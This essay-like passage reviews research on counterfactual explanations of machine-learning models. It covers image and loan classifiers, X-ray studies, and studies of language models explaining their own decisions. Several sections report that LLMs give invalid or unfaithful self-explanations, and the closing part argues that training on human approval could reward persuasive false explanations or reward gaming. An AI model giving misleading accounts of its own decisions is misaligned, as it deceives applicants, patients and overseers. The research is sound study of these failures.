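The therapists in the stroke study could catch a wrong assessment because the explanation conflicted with what they had just seen. Reviewers have no such clue when an explanation looks sensible but misrepresents the model. This can happen without anyone intending it, because many algorithms rely on something other than the model to make their explanations realistic.

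In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It was over 90% accurate. They then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The nearest counterfactual was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for inputs the network classifies with confidence produced what looked like an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. Revise, the method that scored highest on the local outlier factor in the Dublin drawing study, produced something much more like a real 7. All three counterfactuals were valid, because the network gave each image a very high probability of being a 7.

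Revise gets its images from a separate generative network that has learned to compress and redraw the training digits, so its images tend to look like digits. The classifier itself may not have learned what digits look like. The nearest counterfactual suggests that it hadn't, since a few faint changes to a 9 made it classify the image as a 7 with high confidence. Someone who saw only the Revise image would probably conclude that the classifier recognises a 7 much as a person does.

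A lender could do the same by accident if it attached a counterfactual generator trained on its good customers to a poor model. Refused applicants would receive letters with sensible-looking explanations, even if the model's decisions depended on strange factors.

### What the model associates with a class

Altmeyer and colleagues define plausible and faithful counterfactuals in parallel:

$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y^+)\qquad\qquad\text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$$

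Here $x'$ is the altered input and $y^+$ is the target class. The distribution $p$ describes real members of that class, so "plausible" means typical of the data. The distribution $p_\theta$ describes the inputs that the model, with weights $\theta$, associates with the class. A faithful counterfactual for the digit 7 is therefore typical of the inputs the model associates with 7, whether or not it looks like a 7 to a person.

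To find out what a model associates with a class, researchers use its energy, written $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)$. This is the model's raw score for the class with the sign reversed, so low energy means a strong association. Starting from a random input, a computer can repeatedly adjust it towards lower energy while adding a little noise. The resulting inputs are samples of what the model has learned.

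The invented lender's formula shows how strange such samples can be. Its score rises with income and falls with the loan amount, without limit. The application with the lowest energy therefore has the highest income and the smallest loan that the search allows, plus a landline. No real applicant looks like that, but the model contains no information about typical good customers.

Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, builds the energy into the search for a counterfactual:

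$$\min_{x'}\;L(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and distance, which on their own give the nearest counterfactual. The energy term favours inputs that the model strongly associates with the class. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises inputs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set how much each penalty counts.

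Uncertainty is harder to measure than energy, because a network can be confident and wrong. ECCCo uses conformal prediction, which checks the model against examples it did not see in training. The model's errors on these examples determine how much support a label needs to count as a reasonable possibility. Only the label 7 should pass for a clear 7, but both 7 and 9 may pass for a smudge that could be either. The penalty grows with the number of labels that pass, and it is smoothed so that a search can minimise it.

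### The price in realism

Altmeyer and colleagues score both properties with the same average distance:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{dist}(x',x)$$

The result measures the counterfactual's unfaithfulness if the set $S$ contains samples from the model, and its implausibility if $S$ contains real members of the wanted class. Lower values are better for both.

They compared the methods on several datasets and kinds of model. For California Housing, a standard dataset on house values, they reported results for one group of networks with ordinary training and one group of joint energy models, which learn both to classify and to produce realistic examples of each class. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches a simplified description of the data.

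| | Ordinary: unfaithful | Ordinary: implausible | Joint energy: unfaithful | Joint energy: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Revise | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Revise's explanations had almost the same implausibility, or distance from real examples, for both groups of models (0.58 and 0.59), so anyone who judged the models by how realistic these explanations were would have found no difference between them. ECCCo's explanations were more than three times as far from real examples as Revise's for the ordinary networks, but nearly as close as Revise's for the joint energy models. An unrealistic explanation from ECCCo is therefore a sign of a problem with the model that Revise's explanations would hide.

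The faithfulness scores differ less. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's explanations were only about 9% closer to the model's own samples than the nearest counterfactuals were. The gap was smaller still for the simple network on MNIST, where, on a different measure of distance, ECCCo scored 0.243 for unfaithfulness and Revise 0.248. ECCCo's explanations were less plausible in that test, scoring 0.420 for implausibility against 0.301 for Revise. Revise was also slightly more faithful than the nearest counterfactual for both groups of housing models. These results show that borrowing realism can make good and bad models look alike, but not that it makes an explanation less faithful than a plain search would.

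ECCCo also has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for low-energy inputs, and the measure rewards closeness to low-energy samples. Keane and colleagues objected to the same kind of circular check when designers claimed that their methods produced plausible explanations.

The definition has a deeper problem because it relies on a model's energies, which the model's decisions don't determine. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities by comparing the classes. Scores of 2 for "approve" and 1 for "refuse" give a 73% probability of approval, and so do scores of 7 and 6. But the energy for "approve" is −2 in the first case and −7 in the second. If two lenders' models differed only by an amount added to both scores, and that amount varied from one application to the next, they would make identical decisions about everyone but could associate different applications with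 approval. ECCCo could then produce different "faithful" explanations for the two models, although no test of their decisions could tell them apart.

### Training the model instead

If a realistic explanation is accurate only when the model has learned something realistic, one remedy is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a network is still learning. It compares each one with a real member of the wanted class and adjusts the network to associate the real example more strongly with that class and the counterfactual less strongly. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments gradually balance out. The method also uses half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, training the network not to change its prediction for them.

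Measured by average distance, implausibility fell by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and did not change detectably on the fourth. The fall of up to 90% claimed in the introduction comes from a second measure and an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On MNIST, that second measure was too noisy to show a change, although the digits looked more recognisable.

The method can also discourage a network from relying on a feature that people can't change, such as age. The researchers leave that feature out when they compare counterfactuals with real examples, so the network can make its counterfactuals more realistic only through the other features. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, valid counterfactuals that left age alone were then 66% less distant from the original inputs, but on another credit dataset they were 18% more distant. In a separate test, networks were less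 sensitive to the protected feature on eight of nine datasets, but more sensitive on Give Me Some Credit.

These comparisons didn't ask people to judge the explanations, so they don't show whether anyone would find the new ones more convincing. In the Alien Zoo, restricting feedback to typical examples did not help players.

### Changes that people really undergo

An altered file can look like a real person's and still be out of reach for the person who receives it. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose checking the change itself against changes that researchers have recorded in the same people over time:

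$$L(x,e)=\min_{|I|=s}\;\frac1s\sum_{i\in I}\lVert(e-x)-D_i\rVert$$

$x$ is the original file, $e$ is the altered one and $D_i$ is person $i$'s change between two dates. The distance is the average difference between the suggested change and the $s$ recorded changes most similar to it. Suppose a letter suggests earning 15,000 euros more, and the three most similar changes on record are rises of 12,000, 9,000 and 6,000 euros. With $s=3$, the distance is the average of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, which is 6,000 euros. In practice, Asemota and Hooker also divide each feature by how much it usually changes, so a change to a feature that rarely changes counts for more.

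The researchers tested this on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a large patient database. A model used 1,350 features recorded at admission to predict acute respiratory failure within four hours. For each of 229 patients with a positive prediction, the DiCE algorithm produced ten counterfactuals. The researchers compared these with the changes in patients' records over the first four hours.

When DiCE could change any feature, about half of its suggestions altered something fixed, such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. About 74% had a distance above 100,000, which happens when a suggestion changes a feature that never changed in the records. Fewer than a third of the patients got any suggestion that passed the researchers' plausibility threshold, the distance they would expect for a change seen in one patient. When DiCE could change only the twenty features based on vital signs,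 all of its suggestions passed, but it found suggestions for only 120 of the 229 patients.

These records come closer than data-typicality does to testing the "if" part of an explanation. But they show what happens to people, which can differ from what people can bring about. A patient's blood pressure may change over four hours because of treatment, and a change that nobody in the records made may still be possible.

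A second experiment shows that a realism filter can hide a model's reliance on features treated as immutable. Asemota and Hooker used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The data didn't follow people over time, so they simulated changes, letting some people gain education or move to other jobs. An ordinary search produced valid counterfactuals 93% of the time, but 84% of its suggestions changed a feature the researchers classed as immutable, such as marital status or nationality. A search that used the simulated changes never altered an immutable feature, but only 53% of its suggestions were valid.

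One person in the data was a 33-year-old unmarried Black woman in an executive job. The ordinary search changed her age to 38, her race to white and her relationship entry to "husband", and the model then predicted a high income. The realistic search suggested a job in transport, with or without longer hours, but the model still predicted a low income.

The first suggestion changes four things at once, so it doesn't show that race alone mattered, but it gives a reader reason to ask whether it did. The second is easier to believe but wrong about the model. A careful designer would discard every invalid suggestion, but this search would then have no suggestions left for her, and the model's reliance on things she can't change would stay hidden.

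### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A designer who wants to screen out misleading explanations has to choose a measure of faithfulness, and the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for explanations that score or select the important features. They compare three measures:

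- Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and checks how much of the model's score remains.
- Comprehensiveness removes the selected features and checks how much the score falls.
- Infidelity alters the input in various ways and checks how well the importance scores predict the change in the model's score.

For any two of these, there is some model and input for which they rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, a hypothetical lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.9 because she has a high income, a long credit history and no missed payments. Having no missed payments raises the score a lot only when the credit history is long.

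| Features the model can see | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
| Credit history only | 0.3 |
| Credit history and no missed payments | 0.8 |
| Income and no missed payments | 0.7 |

One explanation selects her income and another selects her credit history. Income is better by sufficiency, because it preserves 0.7 of the score on its own, while credit history preserves only 0.3. But credit history is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.2, while removing income lowers it by only 0.1. Both measures describe the model correctly, but they measure different properties of it.

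Shanklin and colleagues argue that the phrase "accurately represents the model" does not settle such choices, and that whoever evaluates an explanation must justify them by the explanation's purpose. This matters for lenders in the United States, where the law requires refusal notices to state the principal reasons accurately.

They write only that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations. The digits suggest that it does, at least in a weaker form. All three versions of the 7 pass the validity test, so it can't rank them, but ECCCo's measure can. The validity test is enough for someone who wants to know whether a particular change would reverse a decision, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model has learned anything sensible also needs a measure like ECCCo's.

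### X-rays with and without pneumonia

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people counterfactuals made by an image generator. They first trained a classifier on chest X-rays to tell healthy lungs from lungs with the cloudy areas that often indicate pneumonia. It classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. They did not try to improve it, because they also wanted to explain its mistakes.

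The generator is based on CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of image into another. One network, $G$, turns images of healthy lungs into images of lungs with pneumonia, and a second, $F$, does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, while $G$ and $F$ learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. Training also requires an image translated there and back to match the original, which helps preserve the patient's anatomy.

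None of this involves the classifier. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl\lVert C(G(x))-(0,1)\bigr\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl\lVert C(F(y))-(1,0)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a healthy image and $y$ is one with pneumonia. The classifier's output $C$ is a pair of probabilities, one for healthy and one for pneumonia. The term is zero only if the classifier assigns every translated image a probability of 1 for the opposite class.

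With the extra term, 94.7% of the translated test images changed the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% without it. The plain CycleGAN can thus produce realistic counterfactuals that are wrong about the model more often than not. The improved version was less reliable for lungs labelled as cloudy, where about one image in eight failed to change the decision.

The user study had 118 participants, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays, and the classifier was wrong about half of them. A slider faded each X-ray into its explanation. One group saw counterfactual images, a second saw LIME heat maps, which mark the most important patches of an image, and a third saw LRP heat maps, which mark individual pixels. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then saw its answer.

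| Advantage of counterfactual images, in standard deviations | Over LIME | Over LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Satisfaction | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the system | Not significant (p = .07) | 0.58 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.66 | 0.85 |

These differences are big, especially for prediction, where the drink-driving experiments found little or no difference. People who saw counterfactual images were also more confident, but only in the predictions they got right.

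However, participants had the explanation in view while they predicted the decision on that same image, so they could work out the answer from the direction of the change. The classifier had presumably predicted pneumonia if moving the slider made the lungs clearer, and healthy lungs if it made them cloudier. A heat map gives no such hint because it shows only where to look. The result doesn't show that people could better predict decisions on new inputs, which is a different task.

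The scores for describing the classifier have another weakness. Mertes and colleagues gave points for mentioning cloudiness because the labels in the training data depended on it, but they did not test whether the classifier relied on it. Participants with heat maps often mentioned the spine, the abdomen or the armpits, and got no points for this. They may have misread the maps, or the maps may have been misleading. But a classifier can also learn to use irrelevant parts of an X-ray, and if this one did, these participants would have been right.

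The only check of the counterfactuals against the model was whether the decision changed. That can't rule out changes to features the classifier ignores, because the discriminators push the generator to reproduce every visible difference between the classes. Suppose one hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases and puts a mark in the corner of its X-rays, and the classifier relies entirely on that mark. The generator would have to change the mark to change the decision, and change the lungs to fool the discriminators. A viewer would see the lungs clear up and conclude that the classifier relies on them.

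### Would a reviewer notice?

A limited search found no experiment that showed reviewers both faithful and unfaithful algorithm-generated counterfactuals and tested whether they could tell them apart. Several similar experiments test whether people notice faults in the model rather than in the explanation.

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions about chest X-rays, half of them wrong. They rated each prediction once with heat maps and once with a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction faded away. An autoencoder, again a separate network, kept the changes realistic. On a five-point scale, confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 higher with the videos than with the heat maps (p = .01). Confidence in wrong predictions rose by a negligible 0.04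 (p = .57), though the researchers had expected it to fall. They write that this raises concerns about overconfidence.

The radiologists did catch some errors. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, describes cases in which the classifier mistook an implanted medical port for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. These explanations helped reveal the model's errors because they showed something medically wrong. If the generator had removed the chest tube and drawn a healthy lung, the explanation would have been more convincing but less useful for finding such errors.

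*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports that altered game screens helped people identify a flawed game-playing program. Participants did about as well with real screens chosen for their similarity. When asked what had helped, they most often named the highlights that marked the changes.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided the separate generator altogether. They used an invertible network, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and can turn any such list back into an image. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the researchers could make a counterfactual by moving the features along the weights $w$:

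$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\bigr)\qquad\qquad f(\tilde x)=f(x)+\alpha\,w^{\top}w$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines exactly how much the score $f$ changes, and the network that makes the decision also generates the counterfactual image. The images showed two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also linked the animals' colour and shape to the class in the training data, then measured which features the classifier had learned to use. Changing the legs reversed 42% of its decisions, changing the colour 7% and the shape 4%.

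In one study, 240 participants saw counterfactuals, another kind of explanation based on visual concepts, or a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, and then said which features mattered to the classifier. Those who saw counterfactuals did about as well overall as those who saw the sorted grid, though they identified some features more accurately. So even when the classifier itself generates the counterfactual images, people may not learn more from them than from a good set of examples. The study had no group that saw realistic but unfaithful images, so it can't show whether faithfulness affected what people believed.

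Reviewers may miss the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness without already understanding the model, and Lakkaraju and Bastani found that explanations can mislead people into trusting a model, as Keane and colleagues report. Reviewers who judge by appearance could even prefer the less faithful explanations, since ECCCo's explanations of a poor model are the more faithful ones by its own measure but look less like real examples.

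Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily with Mertes and colleagues' two generators. They could choose X-rays for which the modified generator changes the classifier's decision and the plain one doesn't. Reviewers would see one generator's version of each X-ray and say whether it changed the classifier's decision, without being told the answer. If they said yes equally often for both generators, they would be responding to realism alone. A second group could see the classifier's decision after each image, which would show whether people can learn from feedback to spot false explanations.

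## Language models that explain their own decisions

A search algorithm finds a counterfactual by trying altered inputs on the model until one of them changes the decision. A language model can write one without searching. After a chatbot refuses a loan application, the applicant can ask what would have led to approval, and the chatbot will write something like "if you had asked for 20,000 euros, I would have approved it". The same system makes the decision and writes the explanation, but nothing in this process checks whether it would have approved an application for 20,000 euros.

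### Testing a model's own counterfactual

Anyone who can use the model can run the test themselves:

1. Give the model the case and record its decision.
2. Ask for the smallest change to the case that would have reversed the decision.
3. Start a fresh session and give the model the changed case on its own.
4. Record whether the decision flips and how large the change was.

The session has to be fresh because a model that still has its first decision in view may be influenced by it.

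One way to measure the size of the change is Gower's distance:

$$d(z,z')=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{R_k}$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the changed one, $p$ is the number of features and $R_k$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values that feature $k$ can take. The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature. The excess distance is $d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the nearest counterfactual. It measures how much further the changed case is from the original than it needed to be.

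Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans of up to 50,000 euros for people who earn up to 100,000. It refuses a man who earns 30,000 euros and asks for 30,000. By trying every combination of income and amount, the bank finds that the nearest application the model would approve has the same income and asks for 25,000, a distance of 0.05. The model might offer either of these explanations:

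| "I would have approved the loan if..." | Distance | Decision in a fresh session | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you had asked for 28,000 euros" | 0.02 | Refused | None, because it isn't valid |
| "you had earned 80,000 euros and asked for 10,000" | 0.45 | Approved | 0.40 |

The first explanation is false. The second is true, but the applicant could have guessed it. He would not learn from either one that asking for 5,000 euros less would have been enough.

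### Valid changes and small changes

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven language models. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect each model's decision on all of them. They could then look up whether a suggested change would flip the decision, and how far away the nearest counterfactual was.

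In one prompt, they asked for any counterfactual revision that would have reversed the decision. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals, first for any revision and then for the smallest.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% |
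| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% |
| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% |

When the models were free to suggest any revision that changed the decision, they nearly always found one, but it was often much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet.

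When the models had to make the smallest revision that would change the decision, most of their revisions were too small to change it. The valid revisions had very little excess distance (0.01 to 0.02 for o3), but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model that always suggests a tiny change will be right whenever the case is close to the point where the decision flips. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

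Mayne and colleagues didn't show the explanations to anyone, but both kinds would probably convince a reader. Most people would accept, usually correctly, that a model would put the largest possible house above $1.5 million. They would also accept that one more bathroom could move a borderline house above that price, though they would usually be wrong.

### Why the small changes fail

The decisions were fairly stable. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions varied only near the point where they flipped. 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

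Poor arithmetic may have limited some of the models. In a separate test, the seven models had to pick the closest of four houses by Gower's distance. Four of them were right between 58% and 72% of the time. The two DeepSeek models and o3 were right at least 98% of the time, but most of their small changes still failed.

Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models don't try to predict their own decisions. They read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B produced before answering questions about house prices. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly but often treated the decision as another model's, and it never considered whether the revised house would change its own answer. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would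 do in a separate session.

All seven models had come out by April 2025. A quick search found no repeat of the test on the leading models released since then, so the percentages may be out of date.

### Rewriting a film review

A newer study suggests that larger models do better, at least with text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two slightly older families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They then made a minimal edit meant to reverse their answer and judged the edited text afresh. The table shows the share of edits that reversed the answer for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting.

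| | Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% → 89% | 12% → 87% |
| Sentence pairs | 20% → 89% | 51% → 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues call this share faithfulness, but it measures what earlier sections called validity. Their test is also easier than the one with house prices. In their example, a model changes "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable". Any competent reader would call the first version negative and the second positive, so a model can pass by writing a typical positive review, even if it can't predict where its own classification would change. The researchers measured how much of the original text was kept, but they couldn't measure excess distance because a review can be rewritten in endless ways.

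They also checked whether the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. For the largest models, 50% to 59% of the edits did. One style of prompt made models list the words behind their answer before editing them. It produced the edits that best matched the human evidence in 15 of 20 comparisons. Compared with the basic prompt, it raised validity in 11 comparisons and lowered it in 9, including all six with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more. A designer who used this prompt with a large model could therefore make its counterfactuals match the human evidence more closely, but slightly fewer of them would be valid.

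### Changing a patient's case

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set a harder task using 150 multiple-choice questions like those in US medical licensing exams. After each of six models answered a question, the researchers chose a different answer as the target. The model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the patient's case that would make the target correct, and answer the revised question. A counterfactual counted as valid only if the model's answer switched to the target and the edit to the case was limited and plausible.

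Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) passed. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for 63%. These rates can't be compared with those for house prices, because here the models had to reach one particular answer and satisfy a judge of plausibility.

Two of the study's examples show that a believable change may reveal little about a model's decision. MedGemma had calculated a dose of 1,500 units of the blood thinner heparin for a man weighing 50 kg. It changed his weight to 100 kg, and the dose doubled to the target of 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini tried to change its answer about the most specific finding for a young man with an inflamed bowel by making him a woman, but the answer stayed the same. The automated judge gave the change of weight 4 out of 5 for plausibility and the change of sex 5 out of 5, although only the change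 of weight had the intended effect.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness slightly differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. They call an explanation faithful if the facts it cites really support the model's current answer, and a counterfactual valid if it names a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate. A model might correctly cite a patient's test results as the reason for a diagnosis and still be unable to say which results would have pointed to another disease. The study measured only validity, so it can't show how often models achieve one without the other.

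Its plausibility results are also tentative, because GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made 837 of the 900 judgements, and no clinician checked them.

The same study found an influence on the model's answers that few explanations would be likely to mention. The researchers added a sentence about the patient's age, sex and race to each case, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The model's answer changed in 20% of 5,400 comparisons. Some changes may be random, or may come from sentences that clashed with the case, such as a 45-year-old in a question about a newborn. But if the added sentence did change an answer, "if you had left out that sentence, I would have answered differently" would be true, and a doctor might find it as hard to believe as the applicant finds the explanation about the landline.

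### Predicting a model from its explanations

Most explanations that language models write give ordinary reasons rather than counterfactuals, and testing a single altered input cannot establish whether those reasons are right. Researchers can still test whether the explanations help people predict the model's decisions (their simulatability), as they did with the drink-driving app.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set out a framework for evaluating a model's explanations of its own answers. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer other questions, or decides that the explanation is not enough to tell. A good explanation should be general, so that it gives the reader information about how the model handles other questions, and precise, so that the reader's inferences match the model's actual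 answers. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what weight the model gives a dollar bill.

An explanation can be plausible without being precise. The one about the hummingbird sounds sensible whether or not the model would compare weights the same way next time.

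The framework measured accuracy only with explanations, so it couldn't show how much the explanations had added. Later researchers have readers predict twice, without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this, as do Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question that needed some general knowledge and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. For example, they might see the answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predict the answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They also rated how confident they were that they could work out the answer.

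| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy is too strong for the human results. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, when the related question added background facts. For questions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote without a set pattern, the change was between −2 and 1 points.

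The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. The volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. One volunteer incorrectly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, based on an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

### Language models as readers

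Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, and explanations seemed to help them much more than the volunteers. Accuracy rose by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the volunteers had to choose yes or no, while the models could also decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

This difference accounts for much of the gap. In one set of questions, explanations raised how often GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed from 57% to 91%, and the accuracy of its guesses from 84% to 88%. Its overall accuracy therefore rose from 48% to 81%. It would have reached 77% if the model had guessed more often but no more accurately. As with the volunteers, the explanations mainly made the model guess more often.

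People and models also often disagreed. On the questions that both had answered, their yes-or-no predictions matched 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models that had learned to imitate people's ratings of explanations did better, but predicting what people will approve of is a different task from reasoning as they do.

### Evidence that the explanations help

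A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and explained their answers. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted how each model would answer similar cases, which usually came from real data and differed in at most two features. The researchers scored the explanations by the share of the possible improvement they delivered:

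$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, or gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores varied a lot by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

This is consistent with the finding that models misjudge the point at which their own decisions would change. An explanation such as "I predicted a low income mainly because she works part-time" can help a reader predict other cases even if the model couldn't say how many hours would have changed its answer. The models were also newer, and most of the explanations gave ordinary reasons rather than counterfactuals.

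To test whether the benefit came from self-knowledge, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. Scores fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Models' own explanations had a small advantage in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that outsiders can't provide. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the replacement. Most of it seems to have come from reading a sensible case for the answer, which any capable writer could supply.

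Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It drove on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Many people would find that principle credible, and only the second case shows that it didn't determine the model's first choice.

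All five readers in this study were language models. Given how often models and people disagreed in Hong and Roth's study, the gains may not carry over to people. In the drink-driving experiments, reading counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions by only a few points.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. If they also train them on ratings of explanations, they reward whatever explanations readers approve of. In the invented loan example, "if you had asked for 28,000 euros" is false and "if you had asked for 25,000 euros" is true, but a rater who sees only the text has no reason to prefer the second. Training on such ratings would not correct the mistake. It could also make false explanations more persuasive, and Hong and Roth's results suggest that readers can become much more confident without becoming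 noticeably more accurate. Neither study trained a model on readers' approval, so this is an inference.

Some newer evidence is more reassuring. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that, in predictions of income, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. If training for approval taught models to hide unpopular reasons, their explanations should be most misleading about features such as race and sex. The researchers also examined versions of an open model, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training. The results suggest that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages, after it had learned to predict text. Those stages usually combine several kinds of training, so the improvement can't be attributed to training for human approval.

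Developers could instead reward explanations that pass a test. If they rewarded only counterfactuals that flip the decision, a model could learn to suggest the largest possible house every time, so they would also have to penalise changes that are larger than necessary. This is practical when they can try every input, as with the house prices, but not for a film review or a medical history.

When a model explains a decision by giving ordinary reasons, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest rewarding it for how much the explanation improves readers' predictions. The choice of measure would matter, because measures of faithfulness can differ substantially in which of a model's explanations they rate as good, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* A model could also earn the reward by learning either to describe its decisions more accurately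 or to make simpler decisions that fit the explanations it already gives. A bank might welcome the simpler decisions if the explanations describe a fair rule, but it would then be using a different model from the one it set out to explain.
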